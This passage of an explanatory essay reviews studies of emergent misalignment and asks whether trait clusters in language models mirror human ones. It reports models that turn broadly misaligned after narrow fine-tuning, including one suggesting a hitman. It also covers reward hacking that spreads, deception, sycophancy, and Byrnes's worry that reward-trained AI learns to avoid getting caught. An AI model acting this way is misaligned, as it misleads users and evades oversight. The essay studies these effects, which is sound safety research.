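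The simplest explanation, that a model trained to refuse one kind of harmful request will refuse others, does not account for all the results. Models trained on examples that followed a particular ethical theory also took on the theory's other views. For example, a model trained on answers based on consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, came to agree more with consequentialist statements than with statements about duty.

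### Are good behaviors related across existing models?

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested 13 existing OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations and found an average correlation of only 0.107 between evaluations. If good behavior were a single trait, a model that did well on one evaluation should do well on the rest. The correlation is very weak but more than chance would produce, since shuffling the scores gave averages of at most about 0.03. Even two tests of whether models game a task's scoring instead of doing the task properly did not correlate strongly.

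The first principal component is the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of their variation as possible. It accounted for 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% in shuffled data. So existing models differ in something like general good behavior, but most of the variation is specific to particular tests.

These weak correlations do not contradict the broad effects of training. As with the fast typists, comparing models with one another can show a different pattern from changing one of them. Existing models differ in size, data and many kinds of training at once, and a change made to improve one behavior may leave another unchanged or make it worse. The experiment, by contrast, changed only what the training rewarded. The correlations are also imprecise because they come from just 13 models, all from one company.

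### The same amount of misbehavior in different forms

The effects of bad training can spread widely and still produce different kinds of bad behavior. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight kinds separately. They include deception, sycophancy, discrimination, false statements, abuse, hostility to human control, and help with weapons of mass destruction or other dangerous activities. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, such as bad legal advice and insecure code, and removed test questions on the same subject as the training data.

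They expressed each change as a share of the room for getting worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 60% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, the shift is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. The table shows the average shifts for five of the models.

| Model | All eight behaviors | Deception | Sycophancy | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
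| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B became worse by almost the same amount overall, but only Qwen3-8B became more sycophantic. Gemma-4-31B hardly changed, except that it deceived more. Fine-tuning on good answers did not make the models worse on average, so the bad answers were responsible. But some of the rise in false statements could come from lost ability, since Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-4B also scored lower on ordinary tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

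Most studies of emergent misalignment report a single rate of bad answers to a few open-ended questions. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the usual eight questions. In 68% of these pairs, the two models' shifts in at least one behavior differed by more than 0.20. Training on insecure code or wrong mathematics gave an average rate of zero on those questions, but the code raised discrimination by 0.18 and the mathematics raised deception by 0.31.

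They also found that one component explained 77.5% of the variation in the eight shifts, and that all eight behaviors rose with it. This is weaker evidence for a single trait of general badness than it seems, because the researchers subtracted each dataset's average profile before calculating the component. The remaining variation was mainly in how strongly different models reacted to the same data. These differences were enormous, ranging from Ministral-3-14B, which reacted strongly, to Qwen3.8-27B, which was almost unaffected.

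A model that changes easily will tend to get worse in every way, much as a bird with more energy can both lay more eggs and live longer. The behaviors will then correlate across models even if they have no particular link to each other. Training the same model in many different ways is more informative about which behaviors go together. Hunter and colleagues did this and needed three factors rather than one to describe their results.

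## Whether linked traits in models come from the text or from the training process

In the experiment that first revealed emergent misalignment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and also gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the rate was only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions.

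In *Emergent Misalignment*, the first report of the experiment, Betley and colleagues also trained other copies for comparison. Copies trained on secure code showed no similar misbehavior. Neither did copies trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for the flaws, for instance for a computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent behind the code matters, since an assistant seems malicious when it hides a flaw from an unsuspecting user but not when it supplies one for a lesson.

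Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests. Emergent misalignment is therefore more than a weaker tendency to refuse.

### Two explanations

One explanation is that the model infers what kind of character would write the training examples. Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious programmer is three times as likely as an honest one to leave a flaw unmentioned. Each example with an unmentioned flaw multiplies the odds by three, so after ten examples they are 59 to 1. If the user asked for the flaw, both programmers would supply it, so the odds don't change. Fine-tuning doesn't literally do this calculation, but it could have a similar effect.

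The other explanation is that a broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues in which models given narrow harmful training learned general misbehavior more easily than misbehavior on one subject.

A toy model shows how this could happen. Suppose the badness of an answer is b + m for medical questions and b for all others. Both numbers start at zero, and training on bad medical advice raises b + m to 1. The two numbers affect medical answers equally, so training raises each to 0.5. Answers on other subjects become half as bad as the medical ones, even though nothing in the model represents a character.

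Now suppose the model already has a strong internal signal for general badness, so that medical badness is 3b + m. Training then changes b three times as fast as m, and b ends at 0.3 and m at 0.1. Badness on other subjects is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, almost as high as the 1.0 on medicine. Both explanations can therefore be right. A broad change may be easy to learn because pretraining already gave the model a representation of bad characters.

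### Looking for the bad character

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a representation in GPT-4o. They fine-tuned copies of the model on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then compared the activations of the original and the copies using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that each respond to particular kinds of text. They picked the ten features, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled misalignment.

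The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. Their explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens bad characters learned in pretraining because those characters make the wrong answers more probable. This matches the persona selection model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah, described at the start.

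The effect also depended on the kind of wrong answer in the training data. Training on cartoonishly bad advice activated features for sarcasm and produced more absurd answers, while subtly bad advice activated a feature for understatement. This fits the idea that the model infers a character from the text, since people who give obviously bad advice, such as never to see a doctor, are often joking. But Wang and colleagues caution that they understand little about how these features produce particular behaviors.

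If the bad characters come from pretraining, a model with no chat training should also become misaligned. Betley and colleagues tested this with a base model from the Qwen family. After training on insecure code, the model answered every question with code, so they placed their questions inside the code of a small web application. In that setting, it gave more misaligned answers than the chat version after the same training. The effect therefore doesn't require chat training, although chat training may still influence it.

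### Villains in web documents

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to trace the features back to text. They first found features in four open models that caused misalignment when strengthened. Strengthening one feature made 62% of a model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then ranked one million web documents by how strongly each activated these features.

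The top documents included many stories about villains, domination and manipulation. Most came from opinion blogs and from fan pages about fictional characters. Features for sarcasm responded to mocking writing on many subjects.

This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the models learned the features from such documents. The models' pretraining data are secret, so Vetter and colleagues used a similar public collection. A feature that detects villains would also respond to villain stories regardless of where the model learned it. A proper test would add or remove the documents during pretraining, which the researchers could not afford.

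Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the documents they had found. The human-written text had little effect. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a run where about a third of the answers were incoherent. When another AI model turned the same material into questions and answers, the rate reached 10.4%, with few incoherent answers. Questions and answers based on random documents gave 4.0% in the same model with the same training settings. The villainous content therefore contributed, but so did the question-and-answer format or something about AI-written text. They suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character from pretraining to the role of the assistant, in which case stories that never involve an assistant would have little effect.

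### Changing what the behavior means

The most direct test of the character explanation is to keep the behavior the same and change what it implies about the character. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and also began to misbehave in other ways. When the instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but the other misbehavior spread much less.

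This result and the teaching control are the best evidence for the character explanation, but both might instead reflect how little the training changed the model. A model that already follows instructions needs to change very little to write insecure code on request, so there may be less change to spread to its other behavior.

Nadaf's study partly addresses this question. Nadaf calculated the first adjustment that fine-tuning would make to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model, once for insecure code and once for the same code requested for teaching. The two adjustments were the same size, so weaker learning couldn't explain a difference in their effects. The insecure-code adjustment pushed the model about 7% harder toward misaligned answers on unrelated questions than the teaching adjustment did.

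The meaning of the code therefore affects the direction of learning, but only slightly. Training on ordinary conversations pushed the model toward misaligned answers more than insecure code did. The effect also did not appear in the model's written answers. After full training, the versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the teaching versions did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The teaching control clearly worked in GPT-4o but not in this smaller model, where misalignment was rare to begin with.

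### Removing a structure that was already there

Nadaf also tested whether broad misalignment depends on something the model has before fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same responses through the model twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. Any difference in the activations therefore came from the description of the speaker. Across four topics, including programming and sports, these differences lay in much the same directions, overlapping about 657 times as much as random directions would.

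Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these shared directions from its activations. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

This is strong evidence that how broadly the bad behavior spreads depends on a structure that exists before the harmful training. It is weaker evidence about what that structure is, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give. Its score for that behavior fell from 0.90 to zero. Removing the directions may have blocked the spread of bad behavior, or it may have left the model unable to portray a reckless adviser at all, in which case it had no narrow behavior to generalize from.

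The origin of the structure is also uncertain because the model had already gone through chat training. Pretraining may have created it, or chat training may have created or sharpened it by repeatedly contrasting good answers with bad ones. The directions overlapped with one that represents the model's role as an assistant, but removing only the part unrelated to that role worked just as well. Nadaf considers repeating the extraction on a base model the most valuable next step.

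### Spread without any characters

Askin and colleagues trained GPT-2-small, a tiny language model, from scratch on sequences of made-up symbols, so that it learned nothing from human text. Each sequence began with a label for a task, such as picking out one item from the sequence, and each task had two acceptable types of answer. In one task, one type was the last item in the sequence and the other was the first item. Neither type was better or more harmful.

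Sequences also came from different domains, which differed in their items and the order in which those items tended to appear. Each combination of a task and a domain is a cell. The model saw both types of answer in pretraining. Askin and colleagues then trained it to give the first type in every cell, as a stand-in for teaching a model to behave well. Finally, they trained it for a few steps to give the second type in a single cell.

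The change spread to other domains and, to varying degrees, to other tasks. In one version with five domains and six tasks, answers of the second type rose by 84 to 93 percentage points on the trained task in all five domains, including one that had almost nothing in common with the training domain. On the other tasks, the rise ranged from almost nothing to 78 points and was larger for tasks that involved choosing items in a similar way.

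A narrow lesson can therefore spread even when no villains, authors or morality are involved. But the middle stage, which trained the model to give the first type of answer everywhere, may have contributed by creating a shared mechanism that the last stage then reversed. Developers also train chat models to be honest, kind and careful together, which could link these traits whatever the pretraining text was like. The base model trained by Betley and colleagues had not had this chat training, so such training can't fully explain why traits are linked in language models.

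The artificial pretraining data also affected the spread, at least for a hard task. Askin and colleagues varied the share of second-type answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%. After training on one cell of the hard task, the rate of second-type answers in other cells was about 7% at the lowest share and 15% at the highest. The spread also rose as a fraction of the rate in the trained cell, from 20% to 37%, so a larger change in that cell does not fully explain the increase. For an easy task, the rate in other cells stayed between 15% and 18% at every share.

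Pretraining data can therefore change how far the effects of later training spread. The experiment varied how common the second type was, not which answers occurred together, so it doesn't show that pretraining determines which traits go together. It also covered only two tasks.

Traits can even pass between models through text that seems unrelated to them. Askin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on solutions to math problems written by misaligned versions of the same model. The training raised its rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 25.6%, though a reader probably couldn't infer a malicious character from the solutions. Training can therefore transmit a set of linked traits through text that doesn't describe them. But the models that wrote the solutions already had the traits, so the result doesn't explain how the traits became linked.

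### Is it only similarity?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the spread is ordinary generalization to similar questions. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations. They then asked each model up to 822 real user questions that could plausibly receive an evil answer. Before fine-tuning, they measured in the model's activations how far each question was from the average training question.

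Closer questions got more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. This figure overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the result from each model's best-performing layer. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

Open-ended questions could explain part of the correlation with distance, because they leave more room for an evil answer and were also closer to the three sets of advice. However, they were not closer to the insecure code, where the correlation still appeared.

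Format also had a large effect. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. Similarly, Betley and colleagues had found that models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when they had to answer in the form of code. Askin and colleagues found that in ordinary language, misalignment spread more readily to the same task on a new subject than to a new task on the same subject. For example, training on bad tutoring affected tutoring in other fields more than training on bad critiques did.

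Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. When they instructed four models to be evil, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged only −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. With the instruction, the correlation varied widely between models; it was −0.66 in one and 0.69 in another. They also found that misaligned models don't always share an internal direction. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction extracted from an insecure-code model raised the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

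These results are stronger evidence against a single evil character that takes over everywhere than against one that fine-tuning makes only partly active. Fine-tuning may be like teaching a clerk to cheat customers at work, which could make him a little less honest at home, while an instruction to be evil is more like telling him to cheat everyone. Similarity also explains where misbehavior appears better than it explains what form it takes. A prompt's similarity to a question about insecure code doesn't explain why the answer would recommend murder rather than, say, give a badly written recipe.

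### What would separate the explanations?

Much of the evidence fits both explanations. Features that control misbehavior could represent a character, or they could be directions that training changes easily. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to almost eliminate misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. The model may have inferred a better character, or broad changes may be as easy to reverse as to make. They also found that reinforcement learning could cause broad misalignment when it only rewarded wrong answers, without showing the model any bad text to imitate. This suggests that training strengthened something already in the model, but a broad change could also have been the quickest way to get a high score.

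The table compares tests on which the explanations differ, taking each in its pure form.

| Test | If the model infers a character | If a broad change is just easier to learn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present the same bad behavior as acceptable | Much less spread | Similar spread, unless the model has less to learn | Less spread in GPT-4o and in the cheating study, but not in Nadaf's judged answers |
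| Train on data with no characters | No particular reason for spread | Spread to similar tasks | Spread to similar tasks |
| Ask questions unlike the training data | Bad answers wherever the character would give them | Fewer bad answers | Fewer bad answers |
| Change which traits go together in the pretraining text | Different traits spread | Mostly the same traits spread | Nobody has run this test on human language |

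Neither the text nor the training process alone explains every result. Most plausibly, human text supplies much of the link between particular traits, such as carelessness with code and cruelty, and the training process determines how much changing one trait changes the other. The training process can also create new links, as the artificial data show.

The last test in the table would be the most informative. Researchers could pretrain two copies of a small model on different sets of stories about programmers. In one set, the programmers who hide security flaws would also be cruel to their families, and in the other they would be unusually kind. Both sets would contain the same amount of insecure code, cruelty and kindness. The researchers would then fine-tune both copies on the same insecure code, without first training them in good behavior. If only the first copy became cruel, the link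 must have come from the text. If both became equally cruel, it must have come from something the copies shared, such as the training process or the meanings of the words.

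## Does a different cause remove the reason to expect the same clusters?

Nobody has yet pretrained two language models on text with different trait clusters, so many researchers rely on human psychology to forecast which traits will go together in models. The objection raised at the start is that human clusters come from genes, partners and childhoods, which models don't have. How strong this objection is depends on the argument for using human psychology in the first place.

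### The argument by analogy

An argument by analogy starts from known similarities between two things and concludes that they are similar in a further way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Thomas Reid. In 1785 he noted that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they had living creatures too. The same form of argument for trait clusters would be:

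1. Language models resemble people in some ways. For example, they hold conversations, give advice and explain motives.
2. In people, honesty and kindness go together.
3. Therefore, honesty and kindness probably go together in language models.

Some arguments of this form are worthless. "Has the same color as" follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as", and swans of the same color often gather in groups, but that is no reason to think that lines of the same length do too. The similarities have to be relevant to the conclusion, however many there are.

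In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions. The known similarities must have a causal connection to the further one, and the two things must not differ in anything essential to that connection. For instance, physicists once based their theory of heat on the flow of fluids. When they discovered that heat is not conserved, the analogy failed by Hesse's standard, because conservation is central to the theory of fluids. Her conditions favor the objection:

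1. In people, honesty and kindness go together because of a cause such as shared genes or upbringing.
2. Language models lack that cause.
3. Therefore, the human cluster gives no reason to expect the same cluster in models.

But Hesse's conditions seem too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed 12 properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, including color, crooked path and noise. He also knew that pointed metal attracts laboratory electricity. He had no causal theory connecting this to the 12 properties, yet he correctly predicted that pointed rods would attract lightning.

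Paul Bartha's more flexible 2010 account requires a clear connection, such as a cause or a mathematical proof, between the known similarities and the further one. It also requires some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case. For example, the square has the largest area among rectangles with a given perimeter, which suggests that the cube has the largest volume among boxes with a given surface area. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways, but only a difference that keeps a similar proof from working for boxes would weaken this argument.

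Medical researchers reason similarly when they extrapolate from rats to people. A rat's tail doesn't matter to a test of a liver drug, but a difference in liver enzymes might. Likewise, a model's lack of hormones matters only if the argument depends on hormones to connect honesty with kindness.

### Losing a reason is different from finding the opposite

Even if the objection succeeds, it only removes a reason to expect the cluster in models. It doesn't show that models lack the cluster, because something else could produce it.

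Suppose a researcher knows that training one trait into a model also raises the other in 30% of randomly chosen pairs. For pairs that occur together in people, she raises her estimate to 60%. If she then decides that the human evidence is irrelevant, she should return to 30%. She would need evidence about models to go down to 5%, such as a series of experiments in which training raised honesty but not kindness.

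One argument holds that evolution made people honest because the genome was too small to encode anything more calculating. This explains why a different process might not produce honesty, but it doesn't show what training does produce. Hunter and colleagues provide evidence of that for some traits. Based on human correlations, training for power-seeking should have lowered honesty and humility by 0.74 standard deviations, but they fell by only 0.04. That result is evidence against a human-like link between these traits in those models, whatever causes the link in people.

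### Text can pass on a pattern without its cause

The best reply to the objection is that models learn from descriptions of people. Suppose a model learns from stories about 100 characters, half of whom are honest. Of the honest characters, 80% are kind, compared with 20% of the dishonest ones.

| | Kind | Unkind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Dishonest | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

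When a new character appears, the model should put the probability that he is kind at 50%. If he then turns out to be dishonest, it should lower the probability to 10/50, or 20%.

The stories might be true accounts of people who were both honest and kind because of their genes, or because their parents taught them both virtues. Or a novelist might have invented all 100 characters and made the liars cruel because readers enjoy hating them. The table is the same in all three cases, so the model learns the same link between honesty and kindness.

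Pretraining favors the link because it improves predictions. We can measure average prediction error in bits, where one bit is the error of guessing between two equally likely options. Without the link, the error in predicting whether a character is kind is 1 bit. With it, the error falls to −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2), or about 0.72 bits. This reduction depends only on the numbers in the table.

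Fine-tuning on one trait could then change a linked trait as a side effect. For example, assume that 80% of honest characters are kind, but only 20% of dishonest ones are. If training on dishonest answers raises the probability that the Assistant is a dishonest character from 50% to 90%, the probability that it is kind falls from 50% to 26% (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), even if no training example involves kindness.

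Marks and colleagues describe a real case in which the link clearly has no biological cause. A model trained to use old-fashioned names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. The two go together because people in the 19th century did both.

In this respect a model is more like a map than like a second planet. A map of a rocky coast has a jagged line on it, although no waves have ever touched the paper. The lack of waves is therefore no reason to expect a smooth line. This suggests a better argument for human clusters, which doesn't start from a resemblance between models and people:

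1. In the training text, characters with one trait tend to have another.
2. The model learns this pattern because it helps to predict the text.
3. Training the first trait into the model makes it act more like the characters who have that trait.
4. Therefore, the model also shows more of the second trait.

Geng and colleagues take their results as evidence for the first two steps. They think any capable system trained on human language would learn much the same structure, though they tested only one model. Marks and colleagues rely on the third step to explain emergent misalignment, saying that "a person who does one is more likely to do the other". They recommend thinking about training as a parent or teacher would. Praising a child for bullying teaches the child to bully, unless the child was playing a bully in the school play, in which case it teaches acting.

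This argument does not depend on what causes human clusters, so the objection about genes and childhoods does not refute it. The argument could still fail for other reasons.

### Facts, beliefs and stories

Writers record what they believe about people, and they also exaggerate. Suppose that 60% of honest people and 40% of dishonest people are kind in reality, but that in novels 80% of honest characters and 20% of dishonest characters are. A model trained on novels will learn the percentages in the novels. We would therefore predict its behavior better by studying stereotypes than by surveying real people.

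This problem is more a reason to change which clusters we expect, and how strong we expect them to be, than a reason to expect none. Models' portrayals of people weaken some real links between traits and add others that real people don't show. In the study by Weatherhead and colleagues, conscientious people were slightly more extraverted, with a correlation of 0.18, but this link was almost absent in three of the sets of simulated people. Claude Sonnet 5 linked enjoyment of hard thinking with agreeableness, although the real people showed no such link.

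The Assistant is an AI, so a model may also base it partly on fictional AIs such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that stays calm and polite while murdering the crew. That combination is rare in people. If it is common among fictional AIs, training a model to be polite could have side effects that we would not predict from human psychology.

Marks and colleagues give an example of this influence. They began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, and the model supplied making paperclips as the goal, a familiar one for dangerous AIs in discussions of AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that later training encouraged this goal, so it probably came from the earlier training text. Because the phrase already implied a secret goal, the example shows what the model draws on to complete such a story, but it is poor evidence that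 the model had a secret goal of its own.

### Knowing a link and acting on it

When a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". The model had learned how people write about their biology, though it has no biology itself. Similarly, a model could learn that kind people are honest, yet not become more honest itself when training makes it kinder.

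Some experiments suggest that models act on what they learn about characters. Marks and colleagues cite work on internal features that respond to descriptions of sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic people. When researchers strengthened one of these features, the Assistant began to behave that way. The model therefore uses some of the same machinery to read about a trait and to show it. But this does not show whether strengthening one trait's feature also changes other traits.

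In an early experiment, Hunter and colleagues found that the changes training makes inside a model only partly match the way traits cluster in its behavior. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base for each of 24 traits and compared its activations on neutral prompts before and after. All 24 changes shared a large part, apparently an effect of fine-tuning itself. They removed that part and looked at pairs of traits that had seemed opposed in the models' behavior, such as caring about people and acquiring resources. The changes for these pairs were no more opposed than those for random pairs. Of the six behavioral clusters they had found by then, only empathy appeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance.

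So a model may have an orderly picture of human character when it plays a role, as Geng and colleagues found, but still change in a less orderly way during training. This comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different models and methods.

### Links that later training adds or breaks

Some of the largest side effects in models have no obvious human counterpart. When Hunter and colleagues trained models to sound more certain, agreeableness fell by an average of 2.2 standard deviations, while the forecast from human psychology was close to zero. Perhaps the confident answers used for training were also blunt. If so, the link between certainty and low agreeableness need not exist in the pretraining text.

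Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also had noticeably different side effects, even when the researchers used them to strengthen the same traits in the same model. If the side effects depended only on which character has the trait, the training method should make little difference. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is partly right but far from a complete explanation.

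Li and colleagues' results raise a different difficulty. Researchers had already found that models trained to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, can become misaligned. In a Qwen model, Li and colleagues compared the internal direction associated with misalignment after this training with the direction after training on bad medical advice, and found a similarity of 0.80, where 1 would mean the two were identical. But in Olmo, another model, the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of only −0.04, even though a malicious character would plausibly supply both.

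The character explanation is a serious guide only if the researcher names the character before the training, because an imaginative researcher can think of a fitting character for almost any result. For example, a defender of the explanation could say, perhaps rightly, that someone who praises out-of-tune recorders is probably trolling, and that trolls also give bad advice.

### Would the links survive temptation?

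The causes of a human trait cluster may also keep its traits together when a person has a strong reason to misbehave. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, divides the brain into parts that learn and parts, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, that contain innate drives. He argues that compassion, friendship, a sense of fairness and spite all develop from these drives. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* endorses his division of the brain, but the circuit he proposes for social drives is still a hypothesis.

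Byrnes calls one of these drives "Approval Reward". He explains in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) that people feel good when someone they admire thinks well of them, and also when they imagine it. They can therefore take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching. Such a drive could connect several virtues, because friends tend to approve of honesty, generosity and loyalty.

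Rewarding good behavior from outside may not have the same effect. Byrnes imagines an owner who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. He thinks the robot would come to want its owner to notice it following the rules, but would not mind breaking them in secret. Il Foglio's *What if AI didn’t want to destroy us* (2026) compares training language models to Adam Smith's account of how people learn morality from those around them. But it concedes that a system trained on human approval learns to win praise, which is different from deserving it.

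Byrnes nevertheless accepts much of the reply about text for current models. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that language models get their abilities almost entirely by imitating people, and that they are not ruthless by default because the people they imitate are not. He fears AI systems that search for whatever achieves a goal. He argues that in such a system, "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying".

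Byrnes and those who find human psychology useful therefore disagree mainly about what happens as developers rely less on imitation. One reader replied to Byrnes that a system built on imitation might keep human-like goals even after a lot of reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues also consider the effect of more reinforcement learning an open question. In the OpenAI experiment described earlier, rewarding good behavior in health conversations improved behavior elsewhere, so reinforcement learning can spread good traits as well as weaken them.

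Text contains some information about temptation, since novels often describe what people do when they expect nobody to find out. It contains much less about a program that can run as thousands of copies or delete the records of its own actions. A person's conscience might keep them honest in an unfamiliar situation, but a model that has only learned how honest people usually behave may have nothing comparable to rely on.

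But human honesty may be fragile too. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes admits that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught. If people are honest mainly for this reason, the same drive would not restrain an AI that was certain it wouldn't be caught. But he also writes that people try to live up to the standards of Jesus or even a cartoon character, who will never catch them at anything. He went back and forth on the question for a long time.

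To test whether kindness and honesty are linked in models under temptation, researchers could train a model to be kinder and then measure its honesty twice, once with signs that people will check its answers and once with signs that they won't. If honesty rose only in the first case, the training would have taught the model to look honest. If it rose equally in both, that would be much better evidence for a human-like cluster.

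### The cases compared

The table lists the causes of trait clusters in people and animals, and training processes that might play a similar role. The entries in the middle column are hypotheses, except the last, for which there is good evidence.

| Cause of the cluster | Possible counterpart in training | What would follow for models |
|---|---|---|
| Genes that affect several traits | Internal features that affect several behaviors | Training one trait would change others, but not necessarily the ones that share genes in people |
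| Choice of partners | Training on a mixture of answers from different models | Those models' traits would go together as long as developers used the same mixture |
| A fast or slow life strategy | None that is obvious, since models do not mature or reproduce | No reason to expect this cluster, except where text describes it |
| Predators, in sticklebacks | Safety tests that eliminate some versions of a model | Traits could go together in models that faced the same tests and be unrelated in others |
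| Breeding for tameness, in foxes | Repeated selection of the most helpful versions | Other traits might spread with helpfulness, though some apparent side effects could be older than the selection |
| Reputation | Users choosing between chatbots | Traits that users notice would become more common |
| Innate social drives | Rewards for answers that people approve of | Models might become good in general or merely good at winning approval |
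| Poor self-control and its consequences | An early bad habit that changes what a model practices later | Links would depend on what happened later in training |
| Early deprivation | Missing or damaged data at the start of training | Several abilities might suffer together, unless later data repaired them |
| Word meanings and shared beliefs | The same meanings and beliefs in the training text | Models would learn the pattern, including its mistakes |

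Genes and a language model's internal features are perhaps the closest match, because one change to either can have many effects. But they needn't link the same traits. A model's features could connect confidence with bluntness, or bad taste in music with bad medical advice, though no human gene does.

The comparison between reputation and users' choices is doubtful. An unhappy user can leave for another chatbot, much as the Chenchu leave a quarrelsome neighbor, but users notice a rude answer at once and may never discover a false one. Suppose a company tries 400 versions of a chatbot, 100 for each combination of honest or dishonest and kind or unkind. Users detect unkindness in 90% of the unkind versions and dishonesty in 10% of the dishonest ones, and the company drops every version in which users detect either fault.

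| | Versions tried | Versions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and kind | 100 | 100 |
| Honest and unkind | 100 | 10 |
| Dishonest and kind | 100 | 90 |
| Dishonest and unkind | 100 | 9 |

About 91% of the remaining versions are kind, but only 53% are honest. Kindness and honesty are still unrelated, since the kind and unkind versions are equally likely to be honest. As with reputation in a village, users would create a link if they treated one fault as proof of the other. But that link would only reflect which versions survive, so the company couldn't infer from it whether training one of them to be kinder would also make it more honest.
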